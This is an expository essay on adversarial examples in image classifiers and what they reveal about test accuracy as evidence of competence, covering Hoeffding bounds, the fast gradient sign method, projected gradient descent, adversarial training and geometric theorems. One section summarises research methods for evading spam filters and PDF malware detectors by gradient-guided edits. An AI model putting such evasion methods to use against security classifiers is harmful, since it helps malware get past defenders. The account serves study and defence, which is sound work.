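# What adversarial examples revealed about average-case accuracy as evidence of competence

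## What a test score measures and what was found in 2013

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ostrich". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Researchers rank classifiers by the share of new pictures they label correctly. Late in 2013, Christian Szegedy of Google and six colleagues reported that networks with excellent scores would mislabel practically any picture after a change too faint for a person to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

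The discovery mattered outside computer vision because it concerned a common inference, that a system which scores 95% on a test can do the task. A theorem supports part of this inference, but the rest depends on an assumption about what could produce a high score, and adversarial examples put that assumption in doubt.

### The held-out test

A computer stores a photograph of a cat as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours, from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple units. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe each unit as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, put through a fixed function. The last layer produces a score for every label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

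To train a network, the developer computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this over many thousands of labelled pictures, called the training set, produces a network that labels most of them correctly. This doesn't show that the network can label new pictures, because it could have memorised the ones it was trained on. So the developer sets some labelled pictures aside, never trains on them, and counts how many the finished network gets right. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split into training and test data "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

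A test score estimates a classifier's true accuracy if all the data, for both training and testing, are random draws from one probability distribution *P* over pairs of picture and label. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain this condition for philosophers in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. It is usually abbreviated as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". True accuracy is the probability that the classifier correctly labels a new picture drawn from *P*, and the test score estimates it in the same way that a poll of random voters estimates a vote share.

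How good an estimate? For a classifier fixed before testing and *n* test pictures, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives

$$\Pr\big(|\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| > t\big) \le 2\exp(-2nt^2).$$

For 10,000 test pictures, a common size, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *t* = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.014. So before the pictures are drawn, there is at least a 95% chance that the score will be within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. The bound is cautious because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gets about one point for 10,000 pictures by using the normal approximation and assuming an accuracy of 50%, the least favourable case. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the same approximation gives less than half a point.

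The formula holds however the classifier works and however many weights it has, as long as the classifier is fixed before it is tested. For *T* classifiers chosen in advance, the right-hand side grows by a factor of *T*, as *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) shows. With a thousand classifiers, the margin on 10,000 pictures widens only to about 2.3 points. If developers look at the scores before designing the next model, the bound no longer applies, and the guarantee that replaces it is exponentially worse in the number of models, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). This is a real concern because researchers have reused the popular test sets for years, but the reuse seems to have done less damage than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites experiments in which newer models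 still beat older ones on newly collected test sets. Overuse of test sets is therefore unlikely to explain what happened in 2013.

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only pictures drawn from *P*. In a 2018 lecture, Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 discovery, gave the everyday example of a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, also pointed out that an attacker can break the independence assumption as easily as the assumption that pictures come from *P*, by finding one picture the classifier gets wrong and sending it repeatedly. A classifier with 99% accuracy is then wrong on every picture the attacker sends.

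The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single picture. If the true accuracy is 95%, the model misclassifies one picture in twenty from the source, and the score doesn't indicate whether the cat is among them. It also doesn't indicate how the model will classify pictures that differ from the cat by a few brightness levels, nearly all of which no camera will ever produce.

The score also doesn't measure why a classifier gives its answers. Suppose most cats in the data sit on sofas. A classifier that responds to ears and whiskers and one that responds to upholstery could give the same answers on all 10,000 pictures, and they would get the same score.

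### From a good score to a learned concept

People nevertheless conclude that a network that labels 95% of pictures from *P* correctly has learned what a cat is. No inequality supports this conclusion, which rests on a separate inference to the best explanation. They reason that guessing cannot produce such a score and memorising cannot produce it on unseen pictures, so the network must have picked up on what makes something a cat.

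That was a natural thought in 2013. The year before, a deep network called AlexNet had won the yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by a wide margin, and networks were beginning to match people on several benchmarks. Before then, as Goodfellow recalled, networks usually made mistakes, so nobody was interested in another way to cause them.

The inference also implies that a tiny change to a picture should not change the network's answer, since anyone who knows what a cat is will still recognize one after someone slightly brightens a few pixels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this prediction in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wrote that one would expect it to hold for a network that does well on unseen pictures, because a tiny change cannot alter what the object is.

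### Evasion before the famous paper

Security researchers had been fooling classifiers for nearly a decade by then. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces the work back to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied linear spam filters, which added up a weight for each word and blocked the message if the total was too high. A spammer who knew or guessed the weights could get through with a limited number of well-chosen edits, such as misspelling a word typical of spam or adding words typical of legitimate mail.

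Linear filters are easy to evade, but whether more flexible classifiers could be evaded too was an open question. Biggio, Corona and colleagues found that they could, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017). The team first specified what the attacker wants, knows and may change, which researchers now call a threat model. They then treated evasion as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker starts from a malicious item and follows the gradient to lower the classifier's score, while staying within a set distance of the original item.

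Biggio and colleagues mainly attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that counted how often certain keywords occur in a file. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so they allowed only additions. The detectors labelled almost all unmodified test files correctly, but adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past the linear version. An attacker without access to the detector, who had to train a substitute on 100 files labelled by it, did only slightly worse. Small neural networks were much harder to evade at first, because their score was so flat over large regions that the downhill search had no slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones fixed this. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments as the first to show that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable too.

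Biggio and colleagues also made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten "3" as a "7", though only as a toy illustration. Researchers in their field expected classifiers to fail under attack, because spammers and malware authors adapt, and they knew that the i.i.d. assumption did not hold there. Classifiers of animal photographs face no such adversaries, which is partly why the next result was more of a shock.

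### What Szegedy and colleagues did

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. Szegedy and colleagues used the same machinery to adjust a picture's pixels while keeping the weights fixed. Given a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* such that the network gives *x* + *r* the label *l*, with every pixel staying in the legal range. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, they minimised the sum of *c* times the size of *r* and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting *c* to get the smallest change they could find that still flipped the label.

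"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that a small change to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and that this worked on every picture tried in every network studied. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. The paper shows a row of altered photographs beside the originals. They are indistinguishable by eye, but AlexNet labelled every altered one "ostrich".

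Their measurements on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, are more systematic. Two networks with test errors of 1.64% and 1.54% fell to zero accuracy on their own training images after a search found distortions averaging about 0.06 in size. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either network on the same images. Noise of size 1 makes the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. The size of the change therefore cannot explain the errors, which come from directions that a search finds and random noise almost never hits.

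Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether each network's flaws came from accidents of its own training. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, then trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second. All three got about 2% of ordinary test images wrong. The table gives their error rates on test images altered specifically to fool the first network.

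| Alteration | Network the search targeted | Different shape, same training half | Same shape, other training half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size the effect on the network that shared no training data is weak, 5.9% against 2.4% for noise. Enlarged by a little over half, the same changes fool it 43% of the time. Researchers call this transfer, and it was probably the most surprising part of the paper. It rules out the comfortable explanation that the errors are quirks of one training run. Separately trained networks err in related ways, so the errors must have something to do with the data or with what all such networks learn from data. (These figures come from small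 networks on digits; for larger image networks the paper had no transfer measurements yet.)

### The panda and the Potemkin village

The picture that made the subject famous came a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. For each pixel, compute whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, then move every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in the harmful direction:

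$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x, y)\big).$$

They applied this "fast gradient sign method" to a photograph of a panda and tested it on GoogLeNet, a network that had won several categories of the 2014 ImageNet contest. According to Codewords' *Neural networks are magical*, GoogLeNet had the right label among its top five guesses 94% of the time. It labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a step of *ε* = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The change is about the size of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, it is lost when the picture is converted to the usual 8 bits per colour, so the example shows how the network behaves but would not work as an ordinary image file.

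The panda is a single example, but the same paper also reports error rates. One type of network misclassified 0.94% of MNIST test digits normally and 89.4% after one step of *ε* = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A change of that size is visible on a digit, but people can still read the digit easily. The problem also affected models other than deep networks. A plain linear model's error rate at telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

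From results like these, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test performance are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared what the algorithms had built to a Potemkin village, after the painted façades that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up along Catherine the Great's route through Crimea, because the classifiers work well on naturally occurring pictures but can fail on inputs that would rarely occur naturally.

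The metaphor is apt but goes somewhat further than the evidence. A high test score was supposed to show that a network had the concept, and having the concept was supposed to keep its answers stable under trivial changes. The experiments found high scores without that stability, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded, without arguing for it, that a high score does not establish that a network has the concept. Philosophers have since proposed accounts of competence that leave open the other possibility, that a network can have the concept and still lack the stability. Goodfellow and colleagues were also less gloomy than the metaphor suggests, since they called knowledge of the flaw an opportunity to fix it.

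### Terms for the rest of the story

Let *x* be the cat photograph and *y* its correct label, "cat". An adversarial example is a version of *x* that somebody has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong although the correct label is still "cat". If the alteration replaces the cat with a dog, then "dog" is the correct label, and a classifier that answers "dog" has made no error. Usage varies, and Goodfellow, who coined the term, later preferred a broader definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, such as the apple in its mesh bag.

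Showing every altered cat to a person would confirm that the answer has not changed, but this is slow and expensive. Researchers instead fix a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow, small enough that they can safely keep the original label. A typical budget is 8/255, which lets each number in the picture move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps. In symbols, the change *δ* must satisfy ‖*δ*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ *ε*, where ‖*δ*‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any single number and *ε* = 8/255.

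Standard accuracy, or average-case accuracy, is what the held-out test estimates: the share of pictures from *P* that the classifier *f* labels correctly as they are. Robust accuracy, or worst-case accuracy, is the share it labels correctly under every change within the budget:

$$\text{standard} = \Pr\big(f(x) = y\big), \qquad \text{robust} = \Pr\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big).$$

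The cat picture counts towards standard accuracy if the network labels it a cat, and towards robust accuracy only if the network also labels every permitted version of it a cat. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the unchanged picture is one of the permitted versions, but it can be far lower. If a network labels 9,500 of 10,000 pictures correctly, but 9,400 of those have a permitted version that it mislabels, its standard accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 1%.

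Hoeffding's inequality also applies to robust accuracy, provided that someone can determine, for each test picture, whether the network labels every permitted version correctly. But there are too many versions to try. A colour photograph of a cat at 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and with up to 17 permitted values for each, the number of permitted versions has about 185,000 digits. An attack that finds a mislabelled version proves that the network fails on that picture, but an attack that finds none may have been too weak.

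The definition of robust accuracy suggests a way to improve it, which is to train on the altered pictures. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small network. Goodfellow and colleagues made the method cheap and described it as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary's changes. Written out in full, adversarial training looks for weights *θ* that solve

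$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization searches for the permitted version of the cat picture that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the network classifies that version as a cat, and the search then repeats on the updated network. In practice, the search may not find the worst version. Goodfellow and colleagues searched with their one-step method and gave equal weight to the loss on the unaltered picture. Their network's error on one-step adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%.

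## Why random testing misses errors that a search finds

In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments, changes of size 0.06 found by search always fooled the network they were designed to fool, while random noise of size 0.1 almost never did. Both alter the pixels by similar amounts, so the difference must come from how the small changes to individual pixels combine. Simple arithmetic can explain this for a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels. Explaining it for deep networks also takes some geometry, and researchers disagree about how much the geometry accounts for.

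### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixels and picks one of two labels according to whether the total is positive. Adding a change *δ* to the picture moves the total by *w*·*δ*, the sum of each weight times the change to its pixel. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most *ε*, the most effective attack changes every pixel by the full *ε*, raising those where an increase pushes the total toward the wrong label and lowering the rest. Each pixel then contributes *ε* times the size of its weight, so the total moves by *ε*‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights.

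Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change. The contributions have the same sizes as before, but about half push one way and half the other, so they mostly cancel. The typical movement is only *ε*‖*w*‖₂, where ‖*w*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers each. If every weight has size 0.01 and *ε* is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, then

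$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.0314 \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96, \qquad \varepsilon\|w\|_2 = 0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \approx 0.017.$$

The coordinated change moves the total 55 times as far as a typical random one. It would change the classification of a picture with a total of 0.5, while a random change almost certainly would not. Fewer than one random change in ten million would move the total by even a tenth of 0.96, so a tester who tried a million would probably never see a shift that large.

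The gap widens with the size of the picture, because the coordinated effect grows in proportion to the number of pixel values and the random effect only with the square root of that number. For a common ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values, the coordinated effect is 388 times as large as the random one. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds to whatever matches its weights, even when much stronger signals are present.

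Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts, because such parts are easier to train. The most common unit passes on its weighted sum if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of these units is exactly linear within each of a great many regions of picture space, and Petersen and Zech use this to prove a version of the argument for networks. If Φ(*x*) is the score whose sign decides the label, an error lies just beyond a distance of

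$$\frac{|\Phi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Phi(x)\|}$$

from *x*, provided that the linear region around *x* extends that far and the true label stays the same over that distance. So a network is fragile at a picture where its score changes steeply compared with its margin. The theorem doesn't show that the regions in trained networks are large enough, which is something only experiments can settle.

### One step and many steps

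An attacker can tell from a linear classifier's weights which way to change each pixel to cause an error. For a network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss instead, which gives the effect of small changes to each pixel of the current picture. The fast gradient sign method, which made a network label the panda a gibbon, changes all the pixels at once in the directions that the gradient shows will increase the loss. It finds the worst permitted change exactly for a two-label linear classifier and approximately for a network.

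The approximation was good enough to be alarming. With *ε* = 0.25 on MNIST digits, one step gave Goodfellow and colleagues an error rate of 99.9% on a shallow classifier. A convolutional network, the type most used for photographs, got 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures wrong at *ε* = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers. (They had rescaled those pictures first, so this *ε* isn't comparable with 8/255.)

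As a control, they also trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes. Under the one-step attack, the network's error rate was 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel by *ε* in a random direction, and 90.4% when each movement was drawn uniformly between −*ε* and *ε*. Both are close to the 89.4% of the network trained without noise, whereas adversarial training brought the rate down to 17.9%. Random noise has an average effect of zero on any weighted sum, so training on it hardly ever includes the harmful combination of pixel changes.

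A stronger search takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack, under the name projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x^t, y))\big).$$

Here *α* is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. The extra steps make the attack a good deal stronger. They would gain nothing if the network were linear over the whole permitted range, because the gradient would then be the same everywhere. Mądry and colleagues found that the harmful changes matched the gradient at the original picture less and less as the budget grew, and that some pointed against it. The linear argument therefore explains why tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't describe how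 the network behaves over the whole permitted range.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether the search succeeded only by luck. For each of several pictures, the team ran the search from 100,000 random starting points within the allowed amount of change. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the altered pictures were about as far apart as random points would be. Evidently, a single picture has many separate errors around it, and random draws still miss them. Networks trained against this search were still 89% accurate on digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks the team tried.

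### Reading the nearest error off the noise

If the noise is large enough for a network to make some mistakes, the error rate helps estimate how far the nearest mistake is from the original input. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) worked out this relation and tested it on real networks.

Take a correctly labelled picture and add Gaussian noise of scale *σ*, meaning an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* for every number. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, at distance *d* from the picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation *σ*, however many numbers the picture has. The error rate *μ* is the chance that it exceeds *d*, which is Φ(−*d*/*σ*). (From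 here on Φ is the usual function that gives the chance of a standard normal variable falling below a value.) Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With an error rate in noise of *μ* = 1% and *σ* = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise itself is typically more than twenty times as long, about *σ*√3072 or 5.5, because all 3,072 numbers in the picture contribute to its length. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over the picture moves each number by about one of its 255 brightness steps. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of about 0.17, so an error 0.23 away would not seem surprisingly close.

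The formula also shows how quickly random testing runs out. These are the distances for noise of scale 0.1 and a flat boundary.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |
| about 1 in 10²³ | 1.0 |

A tester who tries a million noisy copies of a picture and sees no error can be fairly confident that the error rate is below three in a million. Under the flat model, the nearest error is then at least 0.45 away, and 0.45 is less than a tenth of the length of the noise. Confirming a distance of 1.0 by random sampling would take more trials than anyone could run.

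Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise scale at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the formula's prediction, but the agreement is looser for single pictures. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise of scale 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error with the label "indri" (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024, so the noise rate for one wrong label doesn't show how close errors with other labels are.

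For error regions of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a share *μ* of the noisy copies are errors, then at least half of all the copies lie within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error. It does not guarantee this for every copy. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this limit allows. Ford and colleagues found distances near the limit on five networks, so oddly shaped boundaries can explain little of why errors are so close.

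The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean picture at their centre. It allows a network that labels everything within 5.7 of the clean picture correctly and everything beyond that incorrectly. About 1% of the noisy copies would fall outside that distance, the same error rate as before, and a typical noisy copy would be within about 0.2 of an error, but the clean picture would be 5.7 from the nearest error. Ford and colleagues found by measurement that clean pictures do have errors close by.

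One real network behaves a little like the imaginary one. Mądry's adversarially trained digit network resists small changes well, but in Gaussian noise of scale 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels were blacked out or dropped, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4% for the ordinary network. Researchers had already noticed that the adversarially trained network rounds each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help against most kinds of noise.

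### Two spheres

Nobody can write down the distribution *P* for photographs or say exactly where the true boundary runs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems by inventing a task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as "Adversarial Spheres". Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier must tell which sphere the point is on. The right answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so it is always clear whether altering the point has changed the answer.

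"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no mistakes on 20 million fresh points. A gradient search that kept every altered point on its own sphere still found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

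Because the search never left the spheres, every error it found was a legitimate input that the test could have drawn. This counts against a popular explanation, that adversarial examples arise only when an attacker leaves the region where data occur. Random testing found no errors in twenty million draws from the true data distribution, even though nearly every point drawn was close to an error.

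The theorem behind this resembles the one for noise. For any classifier with accuracy *p* on the inner sphere, whatever its design, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions. The best way to keep errors away from other points is to gather them into a cap around one pole. But almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface has to reach nearly that far. Using the formula as an estimate, with *n* = 500, an accuracy of 99% gives a distance of about 0.10. One error in ten million gives 0.23, and one in 10²⁰ still gives only 0.41. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever the error rate was large enough to measure, the distances were close to the best possible.

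The result that bears most directly on whether a high score shows competence came from a simpler network, whose boundary can be written out in full. The network computes a weighted sum of the squares of 500 coordinates and compares the sum with 1. It makes no errors if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned coefficients in this range and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range.

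The classifier still rarely erred on random points because a random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low average out. A search finds errors by putting more of the point's length into the directions with bad coefficients. This is the same mechanism as in the linear argument, but here one can inspect the solution and see that most of it is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues also calculated that, in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier of this form could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still err only about once in 10¹⁴ trials. When they started training from a perfect solution, the average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

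Even simple images such as MNIST digits don't quite behave like points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues defined an artificial error region containing the 1% of digits that lie furthest in the direction in which digits vary most. The average digit is 6.59 away from that region. For an ordinary convolutional network with a test error of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. So no theorem like the one for spheres, which relies on test error alone, can explain why the errors of real digit networks are so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, similarly concludes that the sphere bound by itself probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

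### When adversarial examples are inevitable

Other theorems drop the spheres and ask about picture space itself. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treated a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per number, each running from 0 to 1. Their result needs three assumptions. The probability density of the class never exceeds some finite value *U*, which equals 1 when the class is spread evenly over the cube. The classifier gives the class at most half of the cube. And the classifier gives every point some label. Then, with probability at least

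$$1 - U\,\frac{\exp(-2\pi\varepsilon^2)}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

a random picture from the class is either already misclassified or within a distance *ε* of a point with a different label.

The proof relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, almost every point of the cube is within a short distance of any set that fills at least half of it. If the class has at most half of the cube, the other labels have at least half, so only a tiny part of the cube is further than *ε* from all of them. A class spread thinly over the cube can't put much of its probability in that part. For an evenly spread class and *ε* = 1, the bound is above 99.9%. By comparison, the diagonal of a 3,072-dimensional cube is 55. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) credits Alhussein Fawzi, Saeed Mahloujifar and their colleagues with related results for any division of a sphere, ball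 or cube into a few parts of reasonable size.

The theorem is weak for photographs because its bound depends on *U*, which even a mild restriction on a class makes enormous. If every number in a class stays within four-fifths of its range, the class occupies at most 0.8³⁰⁷² of the cube, so *U* is at least 10²⁹⁷. The bound then guarantees nothing even at *ε* = 10, a very visible change in pictures this small. Photographs are far more restricted than that, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The bound is weaker still for the most common kind of budget, which limits the change to each number separately. At a limit of 8/255, it gives a negative probability even for an evenly spread class. Shafahi and colleagues derived a sharper version for this case, but it is useful only when a class occupies a very small share of the cube.

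The theorem also defines an adversarial example broadly, as any nearby point with a different label. The right answer may have changed along with the label, so the theorem would apply just as well to a flawless classifier, or to a person's own way of dividing up the cube, where the different label would not be an error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes results that use this definition from results that start from a region where the classifier is wrong.

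Shafahi and colleagues were careful about what they had shown, and called the question in their title "ill-posed". They also tested whether the number of dimensions causes the fragility, by enlarging MNIST digits so that each pixel became a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. But the researchers proved that the limit for the best possible classifier only grows in proportion to the picture. Doubling the width and height doubles both the distance needed and the length of every picture as a vector. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule, so the extra fragility of the ordinary ones came from their training. The researchers then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs of 3,072, and found the photographs far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The more likely cause is the variety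 of the pictures within a class, for which *U* is a rough inverse measure.

### Is it only the error rate again?

Ford and colleagues concluded that finding adversarial examples so close to the original inputs is unsurprising, given how often networks fail on noisy inputs. This could be taken to mean that fragility is just another form of the ordinary error rate, which everyone already knew wasn't zero.

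A classifier can have errors near most of its inputs without having any peculiar defect. On the spheres, any classifier that errs once in ten million trials must have such errors, yet people wouldn't usually say it had failed to learn the task. The existence of a nearby error is therefore weaker evidence against competence than the Potemkin comparison suggests.

But for photographs, the error rate that predicts fragility is the rate on noisy pictures, which a standard test doesn't include. That rate can differ greatly from the reported one. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of scale 0.15, and it got only 77.5% of test pictures right in the same noise, while an ordinary network gets 95% right on clean ones. For the spheres, the relevant rate is the standard one, but it is too small to measure by sampling, and only a search revealed that it wasn't zero.

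The difference between error rate and distance to the nearest error is clearest on the digits. Gilmer and colleagues estimated that Mądry's adversarially trained network misclassified 1.4% of ordinary test digits, compared with 0.7% for the plain convolutional network. But its nearest errors were on average about 5.0 away from a digit, compared with 1.3 for the plain network, so ranking the two by test accuracy would put the less robust one first. The 5.0 is probably too high, because the search may have missed some closer errors.

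Test error can be zero even when there are errors nearby. Petersen and Zech give an example in which all the data lie on a line through the middle of a much larger space, with one class on each side of the centre. A flat boundary that crosses the line at the centre classifies every data point correctly, whatever the boundary's angle. But if the boundary is almost parallel to the line, a short step sideways from any point will cross it. Testing more points on the line would not distinguish this classifier from one whose boundary is perpendicular to the line. A search would do so at once because it can test points off the line. The deflationary reading therefore fails for photographs and digits, where the number of errors does not determine their location.

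### How much of picture space a network calls a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start their theory from the space away from the data. Out of all possible inputs, they consider those that a network places in a given class with a probability of at least 90%, and they call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it for "cat", they start from a picture of pure random noise and follow the gradient until the network assigns "cat" a probability of 90%.

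They then measure how many dimensions the samples fill, mainly by the participation ratio. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}.$$

The ratio equals 1 when the samples vary in one direction only, and 3,072 when they vary equally in every direction of CIFAR-10's picture space. It was about 3,060 for a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures and 0% robust accuracy. For real photographs of one class it was about 10, or about 20 by a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples. The samples the network classified as cats looked like static to a person. On ImageNet, a standard network's samples filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, against about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match images with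 captions, gave a similar figure both for the caption "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is where adversarial examples come from. If the network's cats fill nearly the whole space, then every picture of a dog has a "cat" next to it. They make the idea precise with a toy model, in which the set is an ellipsoid of *d* dimensions placed at random in a cube of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

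$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where *R* is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent at all. In each of these the random point and the ellipsoid's centre differ by an average squared distance of 1/6. The second term is whatever gap remains within the ellipsoid's own directions. For *D* = 3,072 the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

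The ellipsoid's size matters as well as its dimension. If *R* is close to zero, the two terms add up to *D*/6, or 512, whatever *d* is, so even a full-dimensional ellipsoid must be large to be close to everything. Salvatore and colleagues chose the radii to match their estimate of the volume of a real network's set. Even with those radii, a squared distance of 50 is much more than an attacker can cover. Changing every number by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3, so the model shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

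Their main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from a public leaderboard of robust models. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that were farther from random starting points. The most robust networks averaged about 250 dimensions, far below 3,060 but still far above the figure for the photographs. In the network with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes went lower, and recognizable horses, dogs and deer appeared in sets with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. All of them had at least 70% accuracy on clean pictures, so poor ordinary accuracy is unlikely to explain it.

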